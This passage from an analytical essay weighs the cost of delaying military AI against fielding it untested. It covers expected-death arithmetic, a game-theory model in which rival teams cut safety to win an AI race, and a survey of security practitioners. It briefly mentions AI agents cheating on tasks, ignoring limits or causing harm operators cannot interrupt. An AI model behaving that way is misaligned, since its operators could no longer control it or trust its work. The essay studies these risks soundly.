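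Anduril replied that finding faults is the purpose of tests. This is a sound defence of the tests, because a company that reported no failures would be hiding them or testing too gently. The Osprey's managers did worse by leaving out the hard flights. The reply is less convincing about safety during the trials, since a test can look for faults without putting a sailor in the water. It also doesn't cover the report that Ukrainian forces, who had been relying on the company's Altius drones in combat, stopped using them in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets.

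### Thirty lives against fifty-five

These cases don't show how often haste causes disasters or how often delay causes deaths. People remember the Osprey because 19 Marines died in one crash and investigators wrote it up, and they remember the MRAP because it became a success story. Hardly anyone writes about a radio that reached units six months early and worked, or about the soldiers who would have lived if a slow programme had been quicker. Armed forces also keep some failures secret. GAO's 40 programmes are a better sample because nobody chose them for their outcomes, but GAO measured delays, not deaths.

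For a single decision, the deaths caused by waiting can still be compared with the deaths caused by accidents. Suppose testers want six more months to finish their work on a new system that would save 30 lives in that time if fielded now. Fielding it now would also cause 15 accident deaths that the tests would have prevented, so early fielding would save a net 15 lives.

Now suppose the system runs on one shared model, with a 2 per cent chance that an undiscovered fault makes it fail everywhere at once and kills 2,000 people. That adds 40 expected deaths (0.02 × 2,000), which brings the total to 55 and makes early fielding worse by 25 expected deaths.

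The result depends heavily on the probability of the shared failure, which nobody knows well. Early fielding breaks even at 0.75 per cent, and most test programmes, especially hurried ones, cannot distinguish 0.75 from 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that six months of testing would remove the shared fault entirely. If testing would remove only a quarter of that risk, early fielding adds 15 + 10 = 25 expected deaths and is again the better choice. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the testers will use the time to look for the shared fault.

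Officials who make such decisions would learn the wrong lesson from experience. In 98 cases out of 100 they would field the system early, save a net 15 lives and conclude that the testers had been too cautious. An official who did this with ten separate systems would have an 82 per cent chance of never seeing a shared failure, even though none of the ten decisions was worth the risk.

Sending the system to only a tenth of the units cuts the expected net loss from 25 lives to 2.5. It would save 3 lives, cause 1.5 accident deaths, and still carry a 2 per cent chance of killing 200, so on average it would kill more people than it saves. But the trial may expose the fault before the other units have the system. A commander might reasonably accept that expected loss for evidence that no test range can supply.

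The figure of 30 lives, treated as fixed so far, may be close to zero in peacetime, because nobody is shooting at the units that are waiting. The benefit of speed is then mostly deterrence, or being ready for a war that may not come. Steckler thinks this is a strong reason to hurry, since the next war may leave no time to adjust. However, he wants the military to use the time before the war to test and train as well as buy.

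### Why a rival who is behind cuts safety

A government might field AI early, even when it expects the losses to outweigh the gains, because it fears that a rival will field it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster.

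A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In a hypothetical race, two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake by choosing just under 0.4. Winning this way is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower cuts safety and wins. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.2 it gets from losing. The race ends with a 60 per cent chance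 of disaster, although both teams would have preferred a safe win by either of them.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent when enmity is 1 and zero when enmity is 0.2. A larger lead makes the race safer, which is an argument for staying well ahead. Adding teams can make it more dangerous. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information does so too, because teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability take more care than teams that can see exactly how much safety they must give up to win.

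The model leaves out much that matters to armed forces. It covers one race for one prize, whereas militaries field thousands of systems and replace them every few years. In the model, a disaster hurts everyone equally, but a drone that attacks its own side mostly hurts the side that built it, which gives that side reason to take more care than the model predicts. Safety work always slows development in the model, though overnight regression tests or an early blast test may cause almost no delay. The model also leaves out rivals' ability to make agreements and inspect one another. It explains how sensible people could end up taking a risk they all dislike, but its percentages are not real-world estimates.

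In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre warns about rivals cutting corners. Each side fears that the other will field a capability first, so it shortens its own testing, and the other side sees this and does the same. This can happen even if neither side believes in a final prize, as long as both believe that being second is worse than being slightly less sure that a system works. The January 2026 memorandum, which ranks moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, is evidence that at least one government reasons this way.

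### Do commanders refuse weapons they don't trust?

The people who would be hurt by a bad weapon often have some say in whether to use it, and this helps slow the race to field AI. Steckler expects that even in a total war no commander would field equipment that put friendly forces at unacceptable risk. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A supplier that wants its product used therefore has a reason to make it reliable.

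Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, adds that testing and training have fallen behind the technology, so troops lack good grounds for trusting it. If so, cutting tests may deliver a tool sooner without getting it used sooner, because troops may leave it unused if they don't trust it.

Relying on troops to reject faulty tools works badly in several situations. Sometimes they have no choice, as when American forces in Vietnam had to fight with early M16 rifles that jammed. Commanders can also reject only what they can see is faulty, and a tool that is right 99 times in 100 will look excellent to a unit that has used it 50 times. And their refusals may not reach anyone who can act on them. For about a decade the Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war, but officers won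 promotion by reporting success, and the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army honoured partly for its commitment to pairing the two aircraft.

Captains' caution about doubtful updates is also least effective against the failures that matter most in the calculation, those caused by a hidden fault shared across the fleet. Refusing an update protects only one ship, and a captain who accepts it cannot see that every other ship has accepted the same fault.

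### Where slowness is the greater risk

Whether the memorandum's claim about slowness is true depends on the particular military AI system, including how many people die while the system is held back, how much harm one failure can do, and whether users can notice a failure and stop it.

| Use | Cost of waiting | Worst plausible failure | Is slowness the greater risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for cheap drones, with a pilot choosing targets, in wartime | High, every day | A lost drone or a missed target | Yes |
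| Missile defence for a city that has none | High if an attack is likely | Friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | Often, if crews can limit automatic firing |
| Supply planning | Moderate | Wrong deliveries, which clerks can reverse | Usually, after a rehearsal of switching it off |
| One model that ranks targets for the whole force | Slower planning | Many wrong strikes before anyone sees the pattern | No, unless reviewers have independent information and time |
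| Armed drones or hacking agents that may be beyond recall | Varies | Harm that operators cannot interrupt | No |

Misalignment hardly matters for the module in the first row, which follows a target the pilot has picked. If it behaves oddly, the unit buys a different one, so "imperfect alignment" can fairly describe a fault that soldiers can tolerate. For an agent with access to networks and weapons, the same phrase could cover cheating on its task or ignoring a limit, and each additional unit that has the agent adds to the harm.

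Missile defence is the hardest case to judge. Urgency justified sending the Patriot's PAC-2 missile to the Gulf in 1991, but it was a poor excuse for the known weaknesses of the Patriot's automatic mode in 2003. Fielding a system early can be right at the time and still leave testing that someone has to do later.

A rival's progress can change an answer in the table only if it makes waiting more harmful. A counter-drone system may belong in the first row if an enemy is about to field drones that existing defences cannot stop. But if the enemy has merely announced a new planning tool, there are no identifiable people whom copying it early would save. Officials who cite a rival's progress as a reason to field a system early should be able to say which units would be worse off from waiting, and by when.

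### What 111 practitioners said

People who work in national security are divided about speed. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had served in the US government, with a median of ten years.

When respondents were asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 per cent chose a balance, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. The three-point gap between safety and speed represents only about three people, though the survey's foreword describes the result as tilted toward caution. Few took an extreme position, with 12 per cent strongly prioritising safety and 2 per cent strongly prioritising speed.

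Respondents agreed more about testing. Asked to rate on a five-point scale how well various measures would reduce catastrophic risk, 74 per cent gave model testing and evaluation a 4 or 5, the best result for any measure. International coordination came last. In written answers, several respondents complained that the government cannot independently check what suppliers tell it. Others wanted the military to move faster and accept some failures in order to learn, which is compatible with independent checks if the failures happen in trials.

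The survey is weak evidence about what the whole profession thinks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through their own professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people already worried about AI are probably over-represented, as the researchers acknowledge. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the work. All the respondents were in the United States. The question about speed concerned AI development in general, so a respondent could want laboratories to slow down and still want jam-resistant drones sent to the front quickly.

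According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but that majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of all 111 respondents. The survey also closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the answers may already be out of date.
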